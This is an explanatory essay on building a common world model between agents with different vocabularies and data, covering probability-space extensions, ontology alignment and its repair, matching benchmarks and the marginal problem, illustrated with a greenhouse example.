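# Building a Common World Model Between Agents with Different Concepts and Data

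## What does it mean for one model to extend two others?

A world model is an agent's internal description of how its environment works, which the agent uses to predict and plan. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Two agents who learn about the same environment from different experience usually end up with different world models, and may even describe the environment in different terms. To pool what they know or plan together, they need a common model that each can accept as an extension of its own.

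Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds, on which they can try out an action before taking it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the present use of the term "world model" back to Craik and finds no consensus on what a world model is. Researchers apply the name to video generators, game-playing agents and robot planners. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a world model broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Zhu allows different models to represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, so two agents can both have good models that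 barely overlap.

Both papers assume that an agent can only partly observe the state of its environment. The state produces the agent's observations, and the agent's actions change the state. A complete world model therefore has to describe the possible states, how they produce observations, and how actions change them.

### Some terms

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that its model uses to describe the world. For example, a gardener's ontology includes seedlings and frost, while a chemist's includes ions. An *observable* is a quantity the agent can measure directly, such as the face a die shows. A *latent variable*, or latent, is an unobserved quantity, such as the bias of a loaded die, that a model uses to explain observables.

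A *probability distribution* gives each possible state a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a fair die, each face gets 1/6. When a distribution covers several variables, the *marginal* over some of them is the distribution you get by summing the probabilities over all values of the others. For two fair dice, the marginal for the first die gives each face 1/6.

*Bayesian updating* is the rule for changing a distribution given evidence. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they total 1. Suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone takes one out at random, tosses it and sees heads. Before the toss, each coin had probability 1/2 (the *prior*). The products are 1/2 × 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/2 × 1/2 for the fair one, which rescale to 2/3 and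 1/3.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy can also measure how much uncertainty about one thing is left after learning another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about which side won the first. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from cases where the coin is close to fair.

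### Alice, Bob and the greenhouse

Alice has learned a model of a greenhouse heater, H, which is on or off, and the temperature, T, which is warm or cold. Bob has learned a model of the same temperature, T, and whether the plants wilt, W, so the two models share one variable. Neither Alice nor Bob alone can say whether the plants will wilt if the heater runs tonight, but it seems they should be able to say something about it together.

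Alice's and Bob's models can differ for three reasons. The first is vocabulary. Alice has no term for wilting, and Bob has none for the heater. It would be harder if Alice wrote "warm" where Bob wrote "28 degrees", because they would then have to discover that they share a variable at all. The second is data. If Alice kept her log on winter nights and Bob kept his on summer afternoons, they will disagree about how often the greenhouse is warm, though neither has made a mistake. The third is their priors. If Alice starts out suspicious of that make of thermometer while Bob trusts it, they may draw different conclusions from the same log.

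*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2008) builds a theory of group opinion that allows for all of these. Group members may have different information and different prior beliefs, and they may hold beliefs about different domains, which covers differences in awareness and concepts. These differences call for different remedies. Alice and Bob can resolve a difference in data by exchanging evidence, and perhaps a difference in vocabulary by using a dictionary, but neither necessarily removes a difference in priors.

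### A working definition

For now, we ignore differences in data and priors. The following working definition is simple and will need additions.

Let M be a model with a set of states and a distribution P over them. *M extends Alice's model if a fixed map f from M's states to hers turns M's distribution into hers.* In symbols, for every event E that Alice can describe,

P(f⁻¹(E)) = P_A(E),

where f⁻¹(E) is the set of M's states that f sends into E, and P_A is Alice's distribution. A *common extension* is a model that extends Alice's and Bob's models at once, with one map for each. In the greenhouse the natural candidate has states of the form (H, T, W). Alice's map forgets W, and Bob's forgets H.

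This is the standard notion in probability theory. The essay *Probability Space Extensions and Relative Products* defines an extension as a probability-preserving map from the larger space to the smaller. Every event in the smaller space then has a counterpart in the larger one with the same probability, and an extension of an extension is also an extension. So Alice keeps all her events and their probabilities when she moves to M, and she can later extend M to include a third colleague's model.

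Alice and Bob fix the map once and use it for every question, because someone free to reinterpret the terms case by case could make almost any model fit. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the map between two belief models is instead a linear function from the features of one to the features of the other. For systems that change over time, de la Rue, in *An introduction to joinings in ergodic theory*, also requires that translating a state and then letting it evolve give the same result as letting it evolve and then translating it.

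Exact recovery is hard to achieve when only one agent has a concept. Stuckenschmidt and Timm, in *Adapting Communication Vocabularies using Shared Ontologies*, describe two software agents that share the terms "domestic animal", "production animal", "cow" and "pig", while one also has a private term, "farm animal". Every cow and every pig is a farm animal, and every farm animal is both a domestic and a production animal, but the shared terms don't determine whether a domestic production animal that is neither a cow nor a pig is a farm animal. A common extension would therefore have to include "farm animal" as a separate term. Stuckenschmidt and Timm are wary of merging whole ontologies, because agents lose some autonomy if they must all use one global ontology. The maps in the working definition weaken this objection somewhat, because Alice can keep thinking in terms of H and T and translate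 only when she needs something from Bob.

### Why the definition is too weak

Any two models have a common extension M, called the trivial product model, even if they describe things as unrelated as Alice's greenhouse and the bond market. This extension is nearly always useless. For Alice and Bob, M's states are all pairs (a, b) of one of Alice's states and one of Bob's, and their probabilities are multiplied as if the two models were independent: P(a, b) = P_A(a) × P_B(b). Forgetting Bob's half of each pair gives back Alice's model exactly, and vice versa.

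A distribution over pairs whose marginals are the two given distributions is called a *coupling*. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) lists the product, or independent coupling, as one that is always available. De la Rue makes the same observation about systems that evolve in time, where the corresponding term is *joining*. Any common extension gives a coupling when each of its states is mapped to the pair of Alice's state and Bob's state that it translates into. Choosing a common extension is therefore the same as choosing a coupling, apart from detail that neither agent's model includes.

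In the greenhouse example, the product model goes wrong in two ways. First, it contains two temperatures, one from each agent, and gives positive probability to states in which the greenhouse is warm in Alice's terms and cold in Bob's. Second, it treats the heater and the plants as independent, so learning that the heater is on does not change the probability of wilting.

Each defect suggests a demand. A good common extension should identify shared things as shared, so that Alice's T and Bob's T are equal with probability 1. De la Rue describes a construction that does this whenever the two models agree about the shared part. Draw the shared variable first. Then draw the rest of each model from that agent's own distribution given the shared variable, independently of the other agent's. For the greenhouse this gives

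P(h, t, w) = P(t) × P_A(h | t) × P_B(w | t),

and the two temperatures have become one. The change shows up in the entropy. The product model's entropy is the sum of Alice's and Bob's. The new model has less, by exactly the entropy of T, which the product model had counted twice.

The other requirement is that M should imply a connection between H and W that neither Alice nor Bob could have worked out alone. The construction above usually does, because it links the heater to wilting through the temperature. But it assumes that once we know the temperature, the heater gives no further information about wilting. If the heater also dries the air, this assumption is false and the implied connection may be wrong. Alice and Bob can't check the assumption from their logs, because neither of them recorded H and W together.

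For some pairs of models, no common extension that respects time can make either model informative about the other. De la Rue calls two systems *disjoint* when the product is their only joining. The simplest example is a system that never changes paired with an ergodic one, meaning one whose long-run averages are the same from almost every starting point.

### When the evidence differs

Now bring back the two logs from different seasons. Alice thinks the greenhouse is seldom warm and Bob thinks it usually is. A model with a single temperature has a single marginal for T, and that marginal cannot equal both of theirs. Strict extension fails. (The trivial product still passes, with its two temperatures, which is one more reason not to trust it.)

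*The common model should equal what each agent would believe after learning the other's evidence.* It would be odd to require strict extension here, because an agent who learns something from a colleague should expect its probabilities to change. In the framework of *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013), all agents start from a common prior, a single distribution over the states of the world, and each agent's present beliefs are that prior updated on what the agent has observed. The common model is then the same prior updated on everything that any of them has observed.

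In the example of the coins from the drawer, suppose Alice sees one toss of the chosen coin, Bob sees another, and both land heads. Each now gives probability 2/3 to the two-headed coin. Someone who had seen both tosses would give it 4/5, and so does the common model. Averaging Alice's and Bob's probabilities would only give 2/3, and relabelling the common model's states would not turn it back into Alice's. Alice should still accept the common model, because she would have reached it herself if she had seen Bob's toss.

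If Alice and Bob had watched the *same* toss, however, the right answer would have stayed at 2/3. How to pool two opinions therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from the opinions alone. According to the abstract of Dietrich's *Bayesian group belief*, the group's belief has a simple multiplicative form when the members' information is independent and a more complicated form when it overlaps. Dietrich also shows that the group's belief can incorporate all of the members' information without anyone having to state it explicitly, which helps when the evidence is too complex to describe or the language has no words for it.

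The greenhouse logs need more care than the coins, because combining Alice's winter nights with Bob's summer afternoons would produce a temperature distribution that is right for neither season. Both logs are evidence for a model with an additional variable, the season. Alice's old model is this new model with the season set to winter. So a conflict in the data can be a sign that both vocabularies lack a term.

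The problem is harder when Alice and Bob have different priors. Then "what each agent would believe after learning the other's evidence" can describe two different models, even when both have seen all the evidence.

### Finer and coarser common models

A common extension is finer than both original models. Agents can also look for a *common abstraction*, a coarser model onto which both of their models map. If Alice and Bob agree about the temperature, the model of T alone is one. They can answer fewer questions with it than with either original model, but it may be all they need to decide whether to open a vent.

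Abstraction also has a trivial case, since any two models map onto a model with just one state, in which nothing can vary. Two models can also share an abstraction by accident. For example, a heater that is on half the time and plants that wilt half the time both map onto the same fifty-fifty, two-state model, but we can't infer anything about either from that. Alice and Bob again need to know that what their models share refers to the same thing in the world.

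Agents can always link their models informatively if the models have a non-trivial abstraction in common, but they can sometimes do so without one. De la Rue shows that two systems with a non-trivial common abstraction always have a joining other than the product, because one can be built by drawing the shared part first. Furstenberg, who introduced joinings, asked whether the converse holds, and Rudolph found a counterexample. It uses a special kind of random process and an independent copy of it. One system is the process itself. The other records, at each moment, the two values that the process and its copy take, but not which value belongs to which. The two systems are dependent, yet their only common abstraction is the one-state model.

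An example with dice shows why. Alice sees the red die. Bob learns the two numbers on the red and blue dice but not which is which, so he can narrow Alice's number to at most two possibilities. Suppose there is a fact that both can determine with certainty. When Bob's numbers are 1 and 2, Alice may have either, so the fact must be the same whether her number is 1 or 2. The same argument works for every other pair of numbers, so the fact must be the same for every roll. Alice and Bob would gain a good deal from a common extension, but there is no nontrivial fact they both know for certain on which to build it.

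### Predictions, interventions and concepts

Even a satisfactory common model does not determine how much the agents agree on. They can agree on predictions, on the effects of interventions, or on concepts, and these are different kinds of agreement.

Suppose Alice and Bob both track temperature and wilting and have the same joint distribution over them. Alice thinks that heat makes plants wilt, while Bob thinks that wilted plants make the greenhouse warm because they give off less water and so cool the air less. Their forecasts will agree as long as they only watch, but they will disagree about whether opening the vents would save the plants. Alice will say yes and Bob will say no. This is why *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires a useful model to predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together.

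Alice and Bob at least share the concepts of temperature and wilting, but agents can have different concepts even when they agree on every prediction. Wentworth and Lorell trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that models with radically different internal structures can make the same falsifiable predictions. In their set-up, two agents assign the same distribution to a pair of observables, and each explains the connection between the observables with its own latent. For example, the observables could be two batches of 500 rolls of the same loaded die. Alice's latent is the bias of the die. Once she knows the bias, she can learn nothing more about either batch from the other. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his latent, and it would pass the same test, because someone who has that record can learn nothing more about the first batch from the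 second. Their forecasts for the rolls are identical, but Alice has a concept of bias, while Bob has a list of 500 numbers from which one can estimate the bias only approximately.

In practice, agents' concepts seem to match far more often than this example suggests. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already mostly narrowed down its likely meanings. But we lack a guarantee that agents' concepts will match. The post *condensation and relevance* describes one attempt to provide it, the theory of condensation, which studies how to divide information into latents so that one can answer any question by reading as little as possible. The hope is that agents who agree on a few objective observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also come to share abstract concepts under some further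 assumptions.

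## How can agents match their vocabularies?

The definition of a common extension assumes that Alice and Bob already have maps from the common model back to their own models. To build those maps, they have to work out which of Alice's terms correspond to which of Bob's. Computer scientists have studied this problem mostly for explicit ontologies, in which someone has written down the classes and how they relate, as in a medical thesaurus or a product catalogue. A set of correspondences between the terms of two ontologies is called an *ontology alignment*.

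### What a correspondence contains

*Dialogue Based Meaning Negotiation* (Santos, Tamma and colleagues) defines a correspondence as a triple ⟨e, e′, r⟩, where e is a term from one ontology, e′ is a term from the other, and r is the relation between them. The relation can be equivalence (≡), where both terms cover the same things, or subsumption (⊑), where the second term covers everything the first does. If Alice has the term "tomato" and Bob has only "plant", the right correspondence is ⟨tomato, plant, ⊑⟩.

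Matching programs usually attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each correspondence. The confidence measures how sure the program is of the correspondence, not how much the terms overlap. For example, a confidence of 0.8 in "tomato ≡ plant" does not mean that 80% of plants are tomatoes.

Sometimes one agent's term has no single counterpart in the other's vocabulary. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ontologies about academic conferences. One ontology has the class "accepted paper", while the other has only "paper" and a relation linking papers to decisions. "Accepted paper" then corresponds to the compound expression "paper that has an acceptance as its decision".

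### From names to an alignment

According to *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), matching programs use the terms' names, their places in the hierarchy, the instances filed under them and the logical axioms about them. A typical program starts with the names. It may count how many single-letter edits turn one name into the other, look up synonyms, or compare numerical representations of the names from a language model. This step has to take little computation per pair, because two ontologies with 3,000 classes each have nine million possible pairs.

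The program then compares each term's position in its vocabulary. If Alice's "tomato" and Bob's "tomato plant" both sit below "crop" and above "cherry tomato", the two terms are more likely to match. If Alice and Bob have labelled some of the same plants, the program can also check whether they applied the two terms to the same ones.

Finally, the program combines these scores and selects a set of correspondences. The selection can matter more than the scoring. *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) uses a *stable* one-to-one selection, meaning that no two terms score higher with each other than with the partners they received. On a standard test with human and mouse anatomy, removing this step lowered the F-measure from 0.832 to 0.728. Changing the weights given to the different kinds of evidence moved the F-measure by less than 0.004.

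The F-measure combines *precision* (P), the fraction of the program's correspondences that are correct, and *recall* (R), the fraction of the correct correspondences that the program found. It equals 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both P and R are high.

### Learning from shared instances

Agents can't match their vocabularies by comparing names if one agent's labels are arbitrary codes. *Handling interoperability by learning ontology mappings* (Roos and Wiesman, 2006) describes a method that ignores the labels and relies on the agents having records about some of the same things. For example, two agents' address books both include Captain Haddock. One stores his street as "Castle Lane 1". The other stores "Castle Lane" under the label "pas" and "1" under "pan".

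First, each agent flattens its records into lists of labels and values, which removes any differences in hierarchy. The first agent sends its record for Haddock, and the second looks for its own record of the same person by counting shared words. Sharing "Belgium" is weak evidence, but sharing "Haddock" and "Marlinspike" is strong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that two records describe the same person is proportional to

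P(e | same person) / P(e),

where e is the set of words they share. The second agent doesn't know the numerator. But it can estimate P(e), the probability of those words turning up by chance, from how often each word occurs in its own records. It accepts a candidate only if the shared words are much less probable by chance than those of every rival. Roos and Wiesman required a factor of 1,000 in their experiments.

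Once the agent has several matched pairs of records, it looks for rules that convert the values in one record into the values in its match, including rules that split or join values. Each pair counts as a vote for the rules that fit it. A few pairs will be wrong, but the probability that *all* the pairs supporting a rule are wrong falls exponentially with the number of pairs.

Roos and Wiesman tested this on artificial ontologies with 1,000 records each, of which only ten described the same things. When the values were drawn from a set of 1,000 words, the agents found the correct mapping in all 100 runs. With a set of 100 words, coincidences were so common that the agents found no mapping in 35% of runs, and in the rest about 84% of the rules were correct. Requiring a 3-to-1 majority of votes made the results worse, because ten shared records were too few to produce that majority. With thirty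 shared records and the larger sets of words, requiring this majority worked perfectly.

The method assumes that each concept has exactly one counterpart, so it fails if one agent has "person" where the other has "student" and "teacher". It also doesn't learn unit conversions. If Alice logs the greenhouse temperature in Fahrenheit and Bob in Celsius, their records of the same afternoons will share hardly any numbers.

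### Agreeing on terms only when necessary

So far the agents have tried to match everything in advance. This is wasteful if they only need to discuss a few things, and it may be impossible if nobody knows which agents will meet. The number of alignments also grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents need 45 to cover every pair. *Developing Semantically Interoperable E-Commerce Systems* (van Diggelen and Dignum, 2007) suggests mapping each agent's ontology to a shared intermediate one, which would take only ten.

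The intermediate ontology can start out empty. In *Combining normal communication with ontology alignment*, van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues let agents keep their private ontologies and add terms to a shared communication vocabulary as needed. The speaker translates a private term into a shared one, and the hearer translates the shared term into one of its own. Communication is *sound* if what the hearer concludes follows from what the speaker meant. It is *lossless* if the hearer also reaches the most specific such conclusion its ontology can express.

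The simplest of their three protocols adds a term whenever the speaker has no exact shared term for what it wants to convey. The speaker teaches the new term by stating how it relates to existing shared terms, then listing examples and counterexamples. The hearer uses these to work out where the term fits in its own ontology. This works only if both agents can refer to the same individual objects and there are enough examples.

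The first protocol is always lossless, but it adds terms that the agents don't need. Suppose the agents share "van", and one wants to report that a certain vehicle is a campervan. Under the second protocol, it sends "van". The hearer has no term more specific than "van" that could apply, so nothing is lost and it replies "OK". If the only shared term had been "vehicle", the hearer would have asked for something more specific, because it distinguishes vans from other vehicles. The speaker would teach it "campervan" only after that request.

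The hearer can also learn from what the speaker doesn't send. If the agents share both "vehicle" and "van", and the speaker sends "vehicle", the hearer knows that "van" would have been too specific. Van Diggelen and colleagues prove that communication is lossless whenever the hearer replies "OK". A third protocol lets agents delete shared terms that newer ones have made redundant.

Agents need more than a shared vocabulary to have a common world model. Van Diggelen and Dignum let agents use acquired terms only for communication, because recording how a new term relates to the old ones is much easier than specifying how an agent should use it in planning. For example, Alice can learn from Bob that "wilted" is a kind of "damaged" without knowing what to do about a wilted plant.

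Agents may also want to keep parts of their ontologies private. In the dialogue designed by Santos and colleagues, one agent names a concept and the other proposes a counterpart with a similar name. They then disclose facts about the two concepts one at a time, and each scores how well the facts match. In one worked example, they need an average score of 1/(2(x + 1)) + 0.5, where x is the number of matched pairs of facts. The required average falls as they match more facts, from 0.75 for one pair to 0.67 for two. Either agent can reject the evidence and ask for more. Santos and colleagues present this as preliminary work and illustrate it with a walkthrough rather than an experiment, so it is unclear how often agents would agree on the right match.

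### When an alignment changes an agent's own ontology

Correspondences that look fine individually can have unwelcome consequences together. Suppose Alice and Bob each keep a list of what grows in the greenhouse, and both use the words "tomato" and "vegetable". In Bob's ontology every tomato is a vegetable. Alice, who has studied botany, uses "vegetable" only for roots, stems and leaves, but she hasn't written down any rule about tomatoes. Now add two correspondences:

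1. Alice's tomato ⊑ Bob's tomato
2. Bob's vegetable ⊑ Alice's vegetable

With only the first, Alice can tell Bob about her tomatoes, and nothing changes in her own ontology. The same goes for the second on its own. But together they give a chain:

Alice's tomato ⊑ Bob's tomato ⊑ Bob's vegetable ⊑ Alice's vegetable.

The merged ontology now implies that every tomato is a vegetable, in Alice's sense of both words, although she never accepted this.

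An enlarged theory is a *conservative extension* of the original if it implies nothing new in the original vocabulary. This condition is the logical counterpart of the earlier requirement that Alice's events keep their probabilities. The merged ontology implies something new in Alice's vocabulary, so it is not a conservative extension of her ontology.

The problem is easy to miss because the merged ontology is still *consistent*, meaning that all its statements can be true at once. If Alice adds the rule that no tomato is a vegetable, the merged ontology implies that tomatoes both are and are not vegetables, which is possible only if there are no tomatoes. The class "tomato" is now *unsatisfiable*, meaning that nothing can belong to it, but a consistency check would not detect the problem until Alice recorded an actual tomato. An ontology with no unsatisfiable classes is called *coherent*.

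A new conclusion is not always a mistake. If Alice had no view on whether tomatoes are vegetables, she might be happy to learn from Bob that they are. But the same conclusion follows logically whether Bob knows something about tomatoes that Alice doesn't or they just use "vegetable" differently, so someone has to check which is the case.

The same thing happens with ontologies in actual use. Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, aligned two that underlie British government data. The Information Exchange Standard (IES) is a vocabulary for exchanging information about people, events and places, and the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM) underlies a project to model the country's infrastructure. Rovai treated 13 hand-picked close matches as equivalences and ran a reasoner, a program that derives logical consequences, on the result. The merged ontology was consistent, but 100 classes,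 including "witness" and "customer", had become unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing could belong to them. The merge also created 218 new subclass relations between classes from the same original vocabulary, such as one that made every investigation a "state".

All 100 new unsatisfiable classes came from one correspondence. HQDM already had 39 unsatisfiable classes, and Rovai had matched an IES class to one of them, "participant". Mapping the IES class to a more general HQDM class instead eliminated all 100.

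### How hard is it to check?

Rovai's check took about two minutes on a laptop, but it covered only subsumptions between named classes, of which there are finitely many. A full test of conservativity also has to cover every compound expression. For instance, it has to detect whether the merge implies that every tomato with blight is a weed, even though neither ontology has a name for tomatoes with blight.

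The difficulty of the full test depends on the *description logic*, the formal language in which the ontologies are written. EL is a small description logic that can express "and" and "has some", as in "plant that has some disease". ALC adds "not", "or" and "has only". Silvio Ghilardi, Carsten Lutz and Frank Wolter proved in 2006 that testing conservativity in ALC is 2ExpTime-complete. This means that the worst-case running time grows as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of some polynomial in the size of the ontologies, and that the problem is as hard as any other solvable within that limit. Lutz and Wolter later showed that the problem is ExpTime-complete for EL, which removes one of the two exponentials. It is still much harder than testing whether one EL class subsumes another, which takes only polynomial time. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*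 (2018) describes decision procedures for both logics that translate the question into one about automata.

Small additions to the language can make the test much harder. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* that the test becomes 2ExpTime-complete when inverse relations are added to EL, so that it can express "is eaten by" as well as "eats". They found the same complexity for testing whether the answers to database queries stay the same. Adding inverse relations, counting and names for individuals to ALC makes the test undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case.

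These are worst cases, and real ontologies may be much easier. Still, Alice and Bob can't generally count on a guarantee that their alignment is harmless. They can check the conclusions they care about, such as those between named classes, and accept that they may miss unwanted conclusions elsewhere.

### Repairing an alignment

The usual remedy is to delete correspondences. A repair program finds the minimal sets of correspondences that together make a class unsatisfiable, then removes at least one from each set, preferably as few as possible overall. In the tomato example, deleting either correspondence would be enough.

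But deletion also discards true information. Suppose Alice and Bob had started with two equivalences, tomato ≡ tomato and vegetable ≡ vegetable. If they delete the second, Alice can no longer tell Bob that there are vegetables in the north bed. If they instead weaken it to "Alice's vegetable ⊑ Bob's vegetable", she can still tell him, and the unwanted conclusion still disappears. They lose only the incorrect inference that anything Bob calls a vegetable is also a vegetable for Alice.

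Rovai uses this idea to repair the alignment between IES and HQDM. His program first adds each correspondence in one direction, moving to a more general target if that causes problems. It then adds the reverse direction, and keeps it only if this creates no new unsatisfiable classes and no new subsumptions between classes of the same ontology. Eight of the 13 correspondences remained full equivalences. The other five show where the two standards differ. For example, every activity in HQDM is an "individual", while IES keeps events separate from "entities". Every IES entity can therefore be an HQDM individual, but making every HQDM individual an IES entity would classify events such as arrests as entities.

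A logically safe repair can still weaken correspondences more than necessary. Rovai gave the ten class correspondences to LogMap, a well-established matching system. LogMap's repair tool also removed all the problems, but it did so by reducing every equivalence to a subsumption in the same direction. Five of them could have stayed as equivalences.

Sometimes a correspondence needs a different target, and deleting or weakening it is not the right repair. Rovai also aligned IES with Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which strictly separates things that persist, such as a table, from things that happen, such as a wedding. Matching an IES "entity" to its obvious counterpart, BFO's "material entity", was harmless on its own, as were three other correspondences without it, but the four together made 101 classes unsatisfiable. Weakening the match to a subsumption still left 100. IES describes an object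 as everything that happens to it over its whole existence, which in BFO is a "history". When Rovai changed the target to "history" by hand, no unsatisfiable classes remained. His program could not have found this repair because it only searches for more general versions of the current target.

### How well does matching work now?

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching systems on common tests since 2004. Twenty systems took part in 2025. The table shows the best F-measure that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report on each of four OAEI tracks, along with that system's precision and recall.

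| Track | Best system | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy (human and mouse) | Matcha | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Conference organisation | ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Digital humanities (average of eight tests) | Matcha | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Conference ontologies in different languages | LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The anatomy result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that only matches identical names already gets 0.77. On the conference track, the same program gets 0.53, and the best system has closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. On five biomedical tests, the best F-measures achieved without training examples ranged from 0.72 to 0.91.

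An alignment with a high F-measure can still be unsafe to reason with. ALIN had the best score on the conference track, but its alignments contained 111 conservativity violations across 21 tasks. LogMap scored almost as high, at 0.64, with 21 violations. An agent that plans to draw conclusions from the merged ontology should probably prefer LogMap.

Most systems also look only for equivalences, which are often a small minority of the true relations. OAEI introduced a track for other relations in 2025. In one of its tests, which matches two product classifications, the reference alignment has 255 equivalences and 17,738 pairs of classes that only overlap. According to OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* of the results, only MDMapper, of the five systems, gave much support to relations other than equivalence. Compound correspondences are harder still. Matcha was the only system to attempt them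 on the main conference dataset, and it got none right.

Asking a user can help agents match their vocabularies. ALIN's F-measure on the conference track rose from 0.67 to 0.79 with a simulated user who always answered correctly. When the user was wrong 20% of the time, it fell to 0.64, which is worse than not asking.

Language models can replace the user in checking uncertain correspondences. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025), LogMap selects these correspondences and a language model labels each one true or false, sometimes with synonyms or parent classes as context. On the anatomy track of the 2025 campaign, a version of LogMap with a language model had a precision of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for ordinary LogMap, but its recall was no better. We should expect this if the language model only judges candidates that LogMap has already found.

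Systems that give language models a larger role have had mixed results. Agent-OM came second on the anatomy track, with 0.92, but scored only 0.21 on a biomedical test about tumours, where LogMap scored 0.74. *AgentMap* (2026) reports better figures for a newer system that looks for equivalences and subsumptions together. It beat LogMap on all four pairs of ontologies, with accuracy on equivalences ranging from 0.75 to 0.98, though accuracy is not comparable with an F-measure.

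Success on public benchmarks may not carry over to new ontologies. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues that applied a prompting method developed on OAEI tests to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on pairs where one concept was broader than the other. The 2026 OAEI campaign has a new track on less familiar material, covering defence, intelligence and security ontologies (OAEI, 2026). *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) ran existing systems on the track's tasks, and they returned widely different sets of correspondences.

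The hardest cases seem to be those where the names are misleading. In IES, an "event" lasts for some time and has participants. HQDM calls this an "activity" and uses "event" for an instantaneous boundary. Rovai found that LogMap, a simpler variant of LogMap and two small language models all matched "event" to "event", even though one of the language models had received extra training on IES. The test had only 12 questions, and larger models might do better. But Alice and Bob could easily make the same mistake, since people who use the same word have little reason to ask each other what it means.

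## When do two probability models fit into one?

Once Alice and Bob have matched their vocabularies and know that they mean the same thing by "temperature", they can ask whether a single distribution over the heater, the temperature and the plants has both of their distributions as marginals. This is a case of the *marginal problem*, the problem of determining when distributions over overlapping sets of variables come from one joint distribution. *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* (Janzing, 2018) traces it to papers by Vorob'ev (1962) and Kellerer (1964). The problem arises whenever nobody has measured all the variables together. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of medical trials, which tend to cover different subsets of treatments and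 patient conditions because testing every combination would cost too much.

### Two models

Two distributions fit into one exactly when they agree on the variables they share. The first section showed why they have to agree. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, prove that agreement is also enough, using the construction described there, which makes H and W independent given T:

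P(h, t, w) = P_A(h, t) × P_B(w | t).

Suppose Alice and Bob have the following probabilities.

| | Warm (T = 1) | Cold (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: heater on (H = 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Alice: heater off (H = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bob: plants wilt (W = 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bob: plants stay healthy (W = 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both give probability 0.6 to a warm greenhouse, so a joint model exists. What does it tell them about the heater and the plants? Take the warm cases first, which have a total probability of 0.6. Within them, the heater is on with probability 0.5 and the plants wilt with probability 0.3. These add up to 0.8, so the two events must overlap by at least 0.2, and they can't overlap by more than 0.3. In the cold cases, which total 0.4, each event has probability 0.1, so the overlap is anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Adding the two parts gives

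0.2 ≤ P(H = 1, W = 1) ≤ 0.4.

If H and W are independent given T, the value is 0.5 × 0.3/0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.275.

Alice and Bob now know that the probability of the heater being on and the plants wilting is between 0.2 and 0.4, which neither knew before. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (Jha and Nechita, 2024) gives the general bounds: two events with probabilities p and q occur together with probability at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q). The heater is on with probability 0.6 and the plants wilt with probability 0.4, so without the temperature, the variable Alice and Bob share, the range would have been 0 to 0.4.

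But they still have infinitely many joint models to choose from, and these can differ a lot. At the bottom of the range, the plants always wilt when the greenhouse is warm with the heater off, while at the top they never do.

The usual choice is the model given by the formula above. Atserias and Kolaitis reproduce a proof by Malvestuto that it has the highest entropy of all the joint models, so in that sense it assumes the least. It may still be wrong. In *Marginals-to-Models Reducibility*, Roughgarden and Kearns consider whether voters vote Republican, support universal healthcare and support tougher gun control. If we know only that each has probability 0.5, the maximum-entropy model makes all eight combinations equally likely, but most voters would probably fall into two opposite camps. Garrido Mejia and colleagues likewise say that maximum entropy provides a guess, not an estimate of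 the true distribution. Causal knowledge can sometimes single out one joint model, as the next section explains.

### Three models

A third agent, Carol, records the heater and the plants but not the thermometer, and her model has P(H = 1, W = 1) = 0.1. She agrees with Alice that the heater is on with probability 0.6, and with Bob that the plants wilt with probability 0.4. Any two of the three models therefore fit together. But the three models do not fit together, because any model that combines Alice's and Bob's must have P(H = 1, W = 1) of at least 0.2.

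This could not happen if all three had kept accurate logs of the same days, because the frequencies over those days would form a joint distribution. So either their logs cover different days, someone has made a mistake, or they use one of their terms differently. Perhaps Carol counts a plant as wilted only once it has collapsed. Comparing the models two at a time would not have revealed the problem.

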